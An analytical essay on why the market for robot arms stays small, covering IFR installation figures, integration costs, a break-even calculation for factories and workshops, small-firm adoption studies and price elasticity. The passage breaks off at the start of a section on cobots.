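# Why the market for robot arms is small, and whether better AI would open homes and kitchens to them

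## How big is the market for robot arms, and who buys them?

A robot arm is a jointed, motor-driven arm that moves a tool or a gripper. Factories use arms to weld car bodies, spray paint, stack boxes on pallets and feed parts into other machines. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of them arms. Hardly anyone owns an arm that cooks, cleans or tidies. A common explanation is that robots see and handle varied objects badly, and a kitchen can't put the same object in the same place every time as a car plant can. If that is right, better AI would open homes, restaurants and small workshops to robot arms, and the market would grow many times larger.

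### What counts as a robot

Most figures on robot sales come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. The IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one independent direction of movement, such as the turn of an elbow. The definition excludes cranes, which need an operator, and lifts, which have only one purpose.

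A service robot does useful work outside industrial automation. The IFR calls it "professional" if a business uses it and "consumer" if a household does. Classification depends on use, so the same arm is an industrial robot when it packs frozen chips in a food plant and a service robot when it fries chips in a restaurant. Success in kitchens would therefore barely affect the industrial statistics.

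Conventional industrial arms can move fast and hard enough to injure people, so factories usually fence them off. A cobot, short for collaborative robot, is a lighter arm with limited force. Makers market cobots as easy to program and able to work near people. The IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots*, which the robot maker FANUC sponsored, describes cobots as a gateway to robotics for new buyers.

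Before a new robot arm can do a particular job, someone has to choose a gripper, build fixtures to hold the workpiece, add safety equipment, write the program and test the result. The cost of everything except the arm is called the integration cost. Many buyers hire a system integrator, a firm that designs and installs robot systems, to do this work.

Under scripted control, an arm repeats motions programmed in advance for known objects in known places. A scripted welding arm with no sensors will go through the same motions even if the car door is missing. Under learned control, a model trained on data determines the motions using input from the robot's cameras and other sensors. Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot, often from a distance. A teleoperated robot can look just like an autonomous one in a demonstration video.

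### Installations in 2025

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to IFR figures reported in Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. About 5 million are now at work, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Workers still far outnumber robots in the world's factories. The IFR's *Press Releases* for November 2026 puts the average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every nine.

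China installed 354,000 of the year's robots, 59% of the total. That was about nine times as many as the United States, the next largest market, which installed almost 38,500. Japan followed with 36,219, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China.

A few industries do most of the buying. For 2024, Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook, gives this split of installations worldwide:

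| Customer industry | Robots installed in 2024 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical and electronics | 128,899 | 24% |
| Automotive | 126,088 | 23% |
| Metal and machinery | 88,777 | 16% |
| Plastic and chemical products | 26,491 | 5% |
| Food and beverage | 20,792 | 4% |
| All others | 77,752 | 14% |
| Not specified | 73,277 | 14% |

Robot installations in China were divided among industries in much the same way in 2025. Electronics makers there installed 96,400 robots, car makers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Together those industries installed 72% of the Chinese total.

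The food industry is the most relevant one to kitchens, because food plants handle some of the same awkward materials, but its robot installations vary sharply from year to year. According to Popa, food and beverage installations in China rose 86% in 2024 and then fell 37% in 2025. In the United States, the IFR reports a 30% rise in 2025, to about 3,000 robots. These numbers are small enough that a few large projects could move them.

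The market as a whole has grown steadily but rather slowly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025 and that output doubles every 98 months, or about eight years. They estimate that output of wheeled robots, most of which are robot vacuum cleaners, doubles every three and a half years. The IFR's counts show a similar growth rate for arms over a longer period. Installations rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, or 9% a year, a rate that doubles installations in eight years.

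Growth was uneven. Installations fell from 552,946 in 2022 to 541,302 in 2023 and barely changed in 2024. They then rose by roughly 61,000 in 2025, and China accounted for about 59,000 of that increase, according to the published counts.

In *Robots and Firm Investment*, the finance economists Benmelech and Zator (2023) found that China accounted for almost half of the worldwide growth in robot installations between 2006 and 2016. Its annual installations rose from slightly over 5,000 to almost 90,000. They concluded that robots were spreading to new countries and doing the jobs they already did elsewhere. A rise in installations therefore doesn't by itself show that robots can do new kinds of work.

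The IFR expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7% a year, a little below the pace of the past decade. Its forecasts can be wrong (the 2025 yearbook expected 575,000 robots for that year, about 28,000 too few), but it has no obvious motive to underestimate growth, since it represents robot makers among others and its president is also an executive at Teradyne Robotics. The IFR names artificial intelligence, machine vision and easier integration as reasons for growth, but it forecasts no break in the trend.

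### What the market is worth

In its *Press Releases* for January 2026, the IFR valued industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. It had not yet published the 2025 count, but dividing by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 per robot.

Other published figures for the robot market are near $40 billion because they use wider definitions. Benmelech and Zator cite an IFR estimate that peripherals and supplementary investments may bring the total cost to three times the price of the robot. Tripling $16.7 billion gives about $50 billion without counting any more robots. Including service robots also raises the total.

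Estimates of US spending on robots depend heavily on which machines are counted. US businesses spent $12.96 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*. But the United States accounts for only about 6% of the world's industrial robot installations, and 6% of the IFR's sum would be $1 billion. Most of the difference must come from what the Bureau includes. Rinehart (2024) explains in *ACES Robotics (Capitalized Expenditures for Robotic Equipment)* that the Bureau's definition covers machines for cleaning, demolition, inspection and surgical assistance as well as welding. Manufacturers account for $7.3 billion of the US total, but the Bureau's 2022 Economic Census, which asked plants only about industrial robotic equipment, puts manufacturers' spending at $3.9 billion. A market total for "robots" is hard to interpret without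 knowing which machines it covers and whether it includes the cost of getting them to work.

On any of these definitions, the market is small compared with what businesses spend on other equipment. Benmelech and Zator calculated spending per worker for a group of developed countries, using robot data that end in 2016. In a typical year, firms installed 0.24 new robots per 1,000 workers. At an assumed €45,000 each, that is about €11 per worker per year. Firms spent €848 per worker on computers and communications equipment, and €1,722 on software and data. Tripling the robot figure to allow for peripherals brings it to €33, about 4% of the spending on computers and communications equipment.

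### Service robots mostly have no arms

Service robots are a much bigger market in units, but very few of them are arms. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots and 34.2 million consumer ones in 2025, according to the IFR release reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots, which carry goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals, made up 117,500 of the professional units, or 47%. Hospitality robots came second, and most of those guide visitors, give information or carry a video link. Professional cleaning robots, mainly floor cleaners, came third. Most of the consumer robots are vacuum cleaners, which handle almost no objects.

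Humanoid robots also have arms, but the IFR counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025. It notes that most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation.

These figures are less reliable than the industrial ones. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. It "strongly" discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The 24% growth in the headline is best taken as a sign of growth rather than a precise rate.

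Households and service businesses buy millions of cheap wheeled robots that each do one job. These figures are much weaker evidence of whether the same buyers want robots that pick things up.

### Who buys, and who does not

In Benmelech and Zator's data, robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment spending across the whole economy. The share was about 2% in manufacturing and, counting peripherals, about 15% in the car industry. Outside manufacturing, it was too small to read on their chart.

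Benmelech and Zator found that robot investment more than doubled between 1995–97 and 2013–15, while its concentration in car making hardly changed. They also compared robots with information technology (IT) at a similar age. Robots took a larger share of business investment in 1995 than IT equipment had in 1980, but IT spending then grew rapidly and passed 1.5% of all capital spending by 2000. After the same twenty years, robots' share was still an order of magnitude lower. Two decades of ordinary improvement did not produce a take-off in robot spending, though the data stop in 2016, before the recent advances in learned control, and so cannot rule out a later one.

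The market looks even smaller when counted in firms instead of money. Benmelech and Zator report that in a 2019 survey of German workplaces, at least 95% had no robot, and a workplace at the 99th percentile had four. The average was still above one because a few sites had very many.

For the United States, the main source is the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. Its 2023 round collected data for 2022, as the Census Bureau (2025) confirms. An essay on the results, *The Robots Nobody Bought*, draws these figures from the tables:

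- 1.3% of firms used robots in production, against 13% for specialised equipment and 32% for specialised software.
- Among manufacturers, 8.3% used robots, against about 30% for equipment and 31% for software.
- Robot use rose from 0.8% of firms with one to four employees to 21.5% of firms with 25,000 or more.

The figure for the very largest firms is imprecise because it rests on small counts, but separate data on manufacturing plants also show robot use rising with size. In the 2022 Economic Census, 6.4% of plants had robots, and those plants employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers. Only 1.6% of the smallest plants had robots, compared with 41% of those with a thousand workers or more. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* labels these data experimental. It also counts a plant as having robots even if it only bought some or recorded spending on them that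 year, which if anything raises the share.

Using an earlier round of the business survey, which covered more than 300,000 firms, Haltiwanger, Kroff and colleagues (2022) also found that adoption of robotics was low and concentrated in large firms.

The Census Bureau's figures for robotic equipment, which it defines broadly, include sectors outside manufacturing. Retailers spent $3.6 billion in 2022, or 27% of the total, though much of that may have gone on machines that carry or clean. The estimates are also noisy. The estimate for construction rose from $26 million in 2021 to $599 million in 2022, but the Bureau does not treat the change as statistically significant.

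*The Robots Nobody Bought* argues that integration cost keeps robots with the big buyers, because a large plant can spread that cost over far more output than a small shop can. The best evidence for this comes from firms that consider robots relevant to their business. About one in five of the smallest of these firms uses a robot, compared with about four in five of the largest. For software, the shares are roughly four in five and nine in ten. Small firms are evidently willing to buy technology, but something about robots in particular stops them.

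A small shop may skip robots because installing one costs too much per part, or because its parts vary more than a scripted robot can handle. Large plants also tend to make the same thing many thousands of times, which suits scripted control, so we can't tell from size alone which reason matters.

The survey also doesn't tell us why some firms see no use for robots. In the same survey, 71% of all firms and 55% of manufacturers called robots "not applicable". Many of these firms, such as law offices, have no manual work for a robot to do. But a machine shop might have chosen that answer either because robots can't do its work or because it decided that installing one would cost too much. If the first reason is common, better AI would open a large market, but if the second is, much depends on whether AI also makes robots cheaper to install.

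About half of the firms using robots (50.8%) told the Census Bureau that they wanted to automate tasks people had been doing. Slightly smaller shares wanted better or more reliable processes (43.6%) or products (41.8%), though the differences are within the survey's margin of error. Quality matters much less in folding towels than in welding car bodies, so a household robot would have to justify its price almost entirely by saving labour.

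### The capability-gap argument

The claim that better AI would open a large market to robot arms is really a chain of smaller claims. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. Robot arms sell mainly where objects, places and motions repeat, because scripted control needs repetition.
2. Most physical work does not repeat in that way. In homes, restaurants and small workshops, things vary in shape, softness and position, and robots perceive and handle them poorly.
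3. People and businesses would pay for robots to do this varied work if robots could do it.
4. Poor perception and handling are therefore the main reason the market is small.
5. Learned control is removing that weakness.
6. So better AI would enlarge the market greatly.

The record of who buys robot arms supports the opening claim fairly well: electronics, cars and metalwork dominate, and large plants are far ahead of small ones. It gives much less support to the claim about demand. In their report, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks, and reason that a robot costing a fraction of a human worker would meet "nearly unlimited demand". Assuming both the ability and the low cost is reasonable when asking how fast factories could build robots, but they are still assumptions, and the cost has to cover hardware, installation and upkeep as well as the intelligence.

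The argument is weakest at the inference to its fourth step. Even if robots are bad at varied work and people want that work done, that may not be what keeps the market small. Four main obstacles could remain even if the AI were excellent. First, robots' hands, touch sensors and motors may be too clumsy, fragile or expensive for the work. Second, installation may cost too much, since each new site needs tooling, safety equipment and testing, and Müller notes that the integrators who supply these skills are "quite often the bottleneck". Third, simpler machines may do the job better, as a dishwasher washes plates without picking them up. Fourth, a household or small restaurant may have too few hours of suitable work, or too little wish to live with a robot, to justify the price.

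## When does it pay to buy a robot arm?

A robot cell is an arm plus everything it needs to do a particular job. The cell pays for itself if it saves enough labour over its life to cover its full cost. Expensive installation raises that cost, and too few hours of work reduce the savings. These are two of the obstacles that could outlast better AI.

### What a working cell costs

*The real cost of robotics* (Tibbo Technology, 2016) lists the costs of a typical assembly cell. The arm cost $30,000 to $60,000, without a gripper, cameras or a stand. A heavy pedestal, a cage with safety sensors, a camera system and a force sensor, which detects when the arm hits something, each cost several thousand dollars more. Buyers often had to commission a custom gripper, and if the job required several tools, a device for swapping them added about 30% of the arm's price.

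The cell also needed fixtures, feeders or conveyors to bring parts to the arm, compressed air, and a controller to coordinate everything. Then someone had to program each small movement, test it and adjust it, usually many times. Most buyers hired a system integrator for this, and Tibbo put the price at roughly double the cost of the parts. Tibbo sells fixture parts and controllers, so it had a reason to emphasize them, but the items it listed are all ordinary.

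An old and common rule of thumb is that the arm makes up about a quarter of the total cost. Soska (2010), in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, credited the rule to "various studies" over the years but named none of them. Soska's own examples only roughly fit it. In one, an $80,000 arm needed perhaps another $200,000 to get into production, which makes the arm 29% of the total. In another, a maker of military aircraft spent $400,000 on a cell around a $100,000 robot, after cost sharing cut the bill from $600,000. Soska warned that the share varies with the complexity of the job, and provided nine worksheets of costs that buyers forget, such as training, manuals, spare parts and freight. Some suppliers quoted the robot's wrist as an optional extra.

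A newer figure comes from *Manufacturing in America*, by Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Manufacturers told them in interviews that the arm is only about a quarter of the cost of installing a robot, and the director of MassRobotics, a robotics organisation, confirmed it. This figure still rests on what people in the trade say rather than on invoices, and they may all be repeating the same old rule. The IFR estimates that the total may reach three times the robot's price, which would make the arm a third of the total or more. A quarter to a third seems a fair guess for an ordinary factory cell.

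After installation, electricity, maintenance, spare parts and support add about 10–12% of the initial equipment cost each year, according to *Robot price*, a guide from HowToRobot, an online marketplace for automation.

### The break-even rule

The firm pays the arm's price P plus the integration cost I at the start and gets its money back in saved labour.

Let w be the hourly cost of labour, H the hours of labour the task takes in a year, and f the share of those hours that the robot removes. The robot then saves w·H·f a year. If upkeep costs m a year, the net saving is w·H·f − m.

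Those savings arrive over several years, and a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. If the firm could earn a return of r on its money elsewhere, a dollar saved a year from now is worth 1/(1+r) today, a dollar saved in two years is worth 1/(1+r)², and so on. Over a life of T years, a saving of one dollar a year is therefore worth

A = 1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + … + 1/(1+r)^T = (1 − (1+r)^−T)/r

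and the firm should buy if

**P + I < (w·H·f − m)·A**

H counts hours of human work. This can differ from the robot's utilisation, which is the number of hours a year it does useful work. A robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours to replace one hour of human work, but that may not matter if it can run at night.

### A factory and a workshop

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Every case assumes a return of 10% and a life of eight years, so A is about 5.33. Labour costs $30 an hour and the arm costs $50,000. Upkeep is $10,000 a year in the factory and $8,000 in the workshop.

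| Case | Arm plus integration | Hours of work a year (H) | Share removed (f) | Net saving a year | Value of savings today | Buy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-shift factory | $150,000 | 4,000 | 0.9 | $98,000 | $523,000 | Yes |
| Small workshop | $150,000 | 600 | 0.8 | $6,400 | $34,000 | No |
| Workshop, integration cut to $10,000 | $60,000 | 600 | 0.8 | $6,400 | $34,000 | No |
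| The same, with more jobs for the arm | $60,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 | $40,000 | $213,000 | Yes |

The factory recovers its money in about a year and a half. The workshop would need 23 years, because it has only 12 hours of suitable work a week. Even if integration cost 90% less, the savings still wouldn't cover the price of the arm alone. The purchase would pay off if the workshop had enough work for the arm.

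To break even, the workshop needs about 1,500 hours a year if the arm and its installation cost $150,000, and about 800 if they cost $60,000. Even if both were free, it would need 333 hours a year to cover upkeep.

With 2,000 hours, the workshop would come out ahead even at the original $150,000, but only if one installation covers all those hours. A small workshop would more likely reach that total by giving the arm several jobs, and under scripted control each job needs its own program and tests, and often its own fixtures. If there are four jobs of 500 hours each, and integration costs $100,000 a job, the total is $400,000 and the workshop would lose a lot of money. The arm pays only if setting up each job costs less than about $41,000. H and I are therefore linked, and cheap integration is worth much more when it lets one arm move between jobs than when it only makes a single job cheaper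 to set up.

The rule also depends on how long the work lasts, which can be much less than the life of the arm. If the factory's order ended after one year, the savings would be worth $89,000, while the cost would be $150,000. The factory could sell the arm or use it elsewhere, but much of the integration work would be worthless.

Companies also buy robots for reasons other than saving labour. One seller of robot systems told Berger and colleagues that "quality is the number one reason people automate". An Arizona company bought a robot for nickel plating, which is hazardous to health, and no longer had to wait 14 to 28 days for a subcontractor. Such benefits add to the yearly saving, but for the original workshop they would have to be worth nearly $22,000 a year to justify the purchase, which is more than the labour the robot saves.

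### Where AI enters the calculation

For work that robots can't do at all, f is zero, and no discount would make an arm worth buying. The capability-gap argument is right about this work, because nothing else in the formula matters until f rises. Once a robot can do most of a job, though, further gains in f are worth less. Each intervention, a moment when a person must help or correct the robot, reduces the saving. But even if the workshop's robot removed all 600 hours instead of 80% of them, the savings would be worth $53,000, less than the $60,000 the robot would cost after the cut in integration.

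AI could lower I by replacing hand-written programs and by letting the arm find parts that no fixture holds in place. If an integrator charges double the cost of the parts, as Tibbo estimates, the integrator's work makes up about half the price of a $150,000 cell. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the cell would still cost $75,000, and the workshop would still need over 900 hours a year to justify it. Getting integration down to $10,000 would also mean doing without some of the physical equipment.

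P might fall if cameras and software can correct the errors of a cheaper, less precise arm. But AI can also add costs, such as extra sensors, computing and software subscriptions. A subscription of $6,400 a year would cancel the workshop's savings at 600 hours.

H has the most room to grow. An arm that switched jobs after a few minutes of instruction could do many small tasks, none of which would alone justify buying a robot. Besides being able to do each task, the arm would have to change tools, reach each workplace and work safely there without new engineering each time.

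### Small firms rarely have one big job

The 1,500 hours that the workshop needs at full price is less than one full-time job, and nearly any manufacturer pays for more labour than that. But the arm pays for itself only if those hours are spent on the same job, or on jobs that it can switch between cheaply.

The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), by Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong, draws on interviews with owners and senior managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, 34 of which had fewer than 500 employees. Between 2018 and 2020, Berger and colleagues asked what technology each firm had bought in the previous five years. They expected to find many robots.

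Researchers found hardly any robots at the small and mid-sized firms they studied in Ohio, Arizona and Massachusetts. The exception was an Ohio car-parts supplier, which had 105 robots after Japanese suppliers bought it and brought it into their networks. Its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. The other Ohio firms together had bought one robot in five years, those in Arizona three, and those in Massachusetts one.

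Virtually all of the same firms had bought other new equipment or software, including 3D printers, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal to a programmed shape. One metalworking firm could set up its new machine tools in a few hours, compared with about 20 hours for its old milling machines, so it could take on smaller orders. Short set-up times seem to have made automation attractive to a firm with varied work, as the break-even rule predicts.

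Most of the small firms made many different parts in small batches. Several owners said they wanted a robot but never won an order large enough to justify one. A supplier to Tesla said he would have bought one if he had known four years earlier how much he would sell to the company, but Tesla made no long-term commitment, so he couldn't count on H or T in the rule. The few firms that had robots used each one for only one operation. An Arizona firm took almost seven years to work out which operation its robot could do well, and blamed the delay on "hubris".

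The interviews covered 44 firms in three states, and MIT had studied more than half of them before, so the counts don't represent American manufacturing. The owners' reasons are more useful, and they give some support to both the capability-gap argument and its rivals. The researchers partly blamed the grippers, sensing and safety of current robots for the difficulty of moving them to new jobs, but said the obstacle was often the total cost. Owners also distrusted integrators, and some suspected them of passing one customer's solutions to its competitors.

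Helper (2026), in *Written Testimony* to the US Congress, listed uncertain orders among the main barriers for small manufacturers, along with finance and a lack of technical staff. Helper, an economist who worked on the MIT project in Ohio, argued that firms often blame a shortage of capital when the real problem is that customers won't commit to buying enough. Better AI would not give a supplier a longer contract, but an arm that could move easily to the next customer's order would make that uncertainty matter less.

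### Large firms can spread the cost

*Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) builds an economic model on the same idea. A firm in the model pays a one-time cost for each task it automates, however much it produces. A car maker that wants to automate welding, for example, has to reorganise the plant, redesign some products and write the programs. It can reuse that work as it adds robots and factories, but has to pay again to automate a different process.

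The estimate of this cost comes from the 2019 Annual Business Survey, which covered 2016 to 2018. Within the same narrowly defined industry, the largest 1% of firms were three times as likely to use robots, and 1.7 times as likely to use specialised software, as firms a little above the middle in size. Comparing firms within an industry removes some, but not all, of the difference in how repetitive their work is.

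Hubmer and Restrepo chose the fixed cost to make their model reproduce this gap, so the gap can't also count as evidence that fixed costs cause it. The model's fit to facts they didn't build in is a better test. They simulated the fall in equipment prices between 1982 and 2012, and adjusted it to match a 20-point drop in the share of manufacturing income that goes to workers. They didn't adjust it to match the typical manufacturer, where workers' share rose from 71% to 74%. In the model, that share stayed roughly flat, which is close. The model's large firms responded to cheaper equipment by automating more tasks, while its median firm found the fixed cost too high and changed little. The model covers all kinds of equipment, so it can only suggest that cheaper robot arms would follow the same pattern.

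A firm doesn't have to be very large for a robot arm to pay off. *The Robots Nobody Bought* reports that plants with 100 to 500 workers accounted for $1.4 billion of the $3.9 billion that US manufacturers spent on industrial robotic equipment in 2022. Very large plants are too few to account for most of the spending.

### Sharing the cost of the AI

Learned control also has a fixed cost, because someone has to train, test and maintain the model. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a similar cost would be worth paying for computer vision, software that interprets images. It gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a perfect vision system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run.

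The researchers did this calculation for the whole US economy outside farming. They identified 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for defects, and surveyed people familiar with the jobs to learn how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years and compared it with what firms of different sizes pay workers for the task over the same period. Engineering alone came to $1.77 million at the start and $243,000 a year after that.

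On those assumptions, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for vision work. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own vision work. The engineering cost is a weak point in the estimate because it came from a single case study of a forecasting system that did not involve images. Even in a bare-bones case with free data, free computing and only $165,000 of initial engineering, the share of pay in tasks worth automating rose only to 49%. Many of the remaining tasks take up so little of any one firm's payroll that even a small project costs too much.

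The proportion rose much more, to 88%, if one system could do a given task for every firm in the country. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because firms' needs differ, firms guard their data, and suppliers have to win customers one by one. They also doubted that general-purpose models would replace specially trained ones, but that doubt looks less justified now than it did in 2024.

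*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task. It estimates that firms building their own systems would automate 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation. If firms in the same narrow industry shared systems, the figure would be 96.7%. The paper's cost model differs from the earlier one, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't show a trend.

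Li and colleagues also explain why full automation is often poor value. The last few points of accuracy cost the most, so it can be cheaper to automate the easy part and pay a person to do the rest. HowToRobot gives similar advice about physical automation, saying that automating 50–75% of a process often balances costs and benefits better than automating all of it. In the break-even rule, the best f may therefore be well below 1. Partial automation suits a factory, where someone is nearby to do the remaining work, better than a site whose owner hoped to run it without staff.

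These studies are about software, which is cheap to copy. A robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks, could spread its training cost over thousands of buyers in the same way. Small firms would gain most because they can't afford to develop their own. But grippers and safety fences can't be copied for free, so sharing a model would reduce the software part of I, and would reduce the rest only to the extent that better control makes the equipment unnecessary.

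Suppliers can also share what they learn from installing robots. The chief executive of Formic, a company that deploys robots in factories, told Helper that it had cut the cost of deployment by about 60%, mostly from experience at more than 100 sites. Formic had learned how grippers and vision systems fail, and used this to design a cheaper robot and train better models. The figure is one company's own and has no breakdown. A 60% cut in the full cost of the illustrative cell would lower it from $150,000 to $60,000. At that price, the workshop with 600 hours of work still wouldn't buy the cell, but one with 900 hours would.

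AI companies promise easier programming and cells that can do several tasks, which would lower I and raise H. In a July 2026 column for Bloomberg, republished by Advisor Perspectives, Thomas Black reported these hopes from a trade show in Chicago but judged them "still just promises". He suggested watching for a rapid rise in robot orders, especially outside the car industry. US orders in 2025 were 36,766, below the 2022 peak of 44,196 and only slightly above the ten-year average.

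## Did cheaper arms and easier programming enlarge the market before?

If a single obstacle is holding back a large market, removing it should make sales jump. Robot makers have already reduced several obstacles by cutting the price of arms, making some arms much easier to program, and training warehouse arms to pick up varied packages.

### The long fall in prices

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied industrial robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots became around 80% cheaper over that period after adjustment for quality, according to Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*. With this adjustment, a robot that costs the same as last year's but works faster or more precisely counts as cheaper.

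Robot use grew strongly in those countries. Yet Denain and Rivière describe a long plateau in the world's output of arms, which ended only when China's manufacturing boom set off new growth in the 2010s. Both can be true, because the number of robots at work keeps rising as long as firms install more than they scrap. But you wouldn't expect output to plateau if a high price had been holding back a much larger market.

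Improvement in robot quality has since slowed significantly, according to *Measuring Robot Quality*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research that compares robot prices in Japan from 1990 to 2018 with and without adjustment for quality.

Recent Japanese sales show no new collapse in plain prices either. Members of the Japan Robot Association (JARA) exported 7,499 welding robots for 18.8 billion yen in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026). That is about 2.5 million yen each ($17,000 at 150 yen to the dollar), about 1.5% more than a year earlier. Members' total shipments rose 5.4% in number and 22.1% in value, so the average price per machine rose about 16%. Much of that rise came from a shift toward more expensive machines. Machines that place components on circuit boards cost about 20 million yen each, and exports of them account for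 nearly two-thirds of the increase in value.

### How much more do firms buy when robots get cheaper?

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) estimates that in Japan between 1978 and 2017, each 1% fall in the price of robots raised purchases by 1.54%.

The effect of price on robot sales is hard to measure because sales also affect prices. A boom in car making might raise both robot orders and robot prices, or it might let robot makers cut their costs by producing more. Comparing each year's price with that year's sales would not separate these effects.

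Adachi and colleagues got around the problem by using differences in the kinds of robots that industries buy. Around 1980, makers of transport equipment, including cars, spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery spent 3% on welding robots and 76% on assembly robots. Welding robots then fell in price faster than assembly robots, partly because the companies making welding robots switched from hydraulic drives to electric motors.

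If welding robots became 40% cheaper and no other price changed, the average price of a robot would fall by about 18% for transport-equipment makers and about 1% for electrical-equipment makers. If transport-equipment makers also increased their robot purchases by more, the larger price drop would be a likely reason. Adachi and colleagues made this kind of comparison across 13 industries, using five-year averages.

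The two biggest buying industries may be large enough to move the price themselves, since they bought 68% of the robots sold within Japan in 2017, measured by value. The economists therefore repeated the analysis without those industries. They also repeated it with export prices and with prices calculated only from sales to other industries. Their main results held up.

The estimate combines the effects of lower prices and better robots, because the technical progress that made robots cheaper also let them do more tasks. Adachi and colleagues couldn't observe that second effect directly, so they used the price to stand for both. A discount on an otherwise unchanged robot would therefore probably raise sales by less than 1.54% for each 1% off.

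The method also leaves out changes that affected all of Japanese industry at once, and those changes were large. In the economists' data, Japanese industry spent about five times as much on robots around 1990 as around 1980. By the mid-2010s that spending had fallen by roughly half, even though welding robots had kept getting cheaper. Lower prices made robots sell better than they otherwise would have, but the market still shrank. The economists attribute the later fall in the number of robots at work to the decline of manufacturing and low returns on investment in Japan.

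The price cuts did little to change what factories used robots for. Welding accounted for 46% of transport-equipment makers' robot spending at the start of the period and 43% at the end. Adachi and colleagues found the same stability across most of the data, except for a shift in electronics caused by a change in how JARA classified robots.

### What an elasticity of 1.5 implies

If the elasticity is 1.5, multiplying the price by k multiplies the number of robots sold by k^−1.5. Revenue is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of k^−0.5. The last column of this table applies that factor to the IFR's figure for the annual value of industrial robot installations, $16.7 billion.

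| Fall in price | Units sold | Revenue | Size of the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | $24 billion |
| 80% | 11 times | 2.2 times | $37 billion |
| 90% | 32 times | 3.2 times | $53 billion |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 10 times | $167 billion |

Raising revenue tenfold would take a hundredfold cut in price, or about seventyfold with the unrounded figure of 1.54. A hundredfold cut would lower the average price of a robot from about $31,000 to $310. A two-arm set can already cost as little as $2,000, according to *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) by Dream Labs, which sells AI control for robots. But the company also points out that a robot has to be useful before people want to buy it. A very large market would have to come mainly from new uses.

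The table doesn't cover cheaper installation, but the Japanese estimate may be more encouraging on that point than it looks. The arm is only a quarter to a third of the cost of a working cell. If the other costs didn't change, a 1% fall in the price of the arm cut the full cost by only 0.25–0.33%, and firms still bought 1.5% more robots. Measured against the full cost, the elasticity would then be between about 4.6 and 6.2. That is almost certainly too high, because some of the extra purchases were due to robots' wider abilities, and installation may have become cheaper over the same years. Even so, the price history doesn't show that a large cut in integration cost would also have a modest effect.

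An elasticity measured in factories may not carry over to homes. A factory that already has forty welding robots knows what a forty-first would do, and it has engineers to install it. Most homes have no arm and no proven job for one, so even a large percentage increase would add few arms. A constant elasticity could also underestimate growth, because sales of a household product can take off once it becomes useful and its price falls to a level many families can afford. Even among factories, Japan is an unusual case. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the economists call its experience "peculiar" because Japan adopted robots very early and made them domestically.

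The best example of a price cut that did open a market is in four-legged robots. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers, led by Unitree, undercut the American maker Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with entry-level models at about $1,600. Output rose from a few thousand a year to about 81,000 in 2025. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 90% price cut would increase units 32-fold, and the actual increase seems to have been roughly that large. Customers bought the robots for inspection, security and surveillance, which a walking robot with a camera can do without handling anything. The comparison is loose, since a $1,600 robot isn't the same product as one that costs ten times more. Still, it suggests that price cuts work well when a machine can do something useful out of the box.

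### Cobots and the small firm

Cobots were meant to bring arms closer to that condition. Universal Robots, a Danish company, launched the first one in 2008. According to *The Unrealizable Promise of Robotics Democratization*, by the market research firm ABI Research, a worker with no special training was supposed to be able to give the arm a new task within minutes. A small firm could then automate simple jobs, such as loading a machine tool, without connecting the arm to its other software. ABI Research thinks the potential market among small manufacturers and logistics firms "eclipses" the one in heavy industry, if anyone can reach it.

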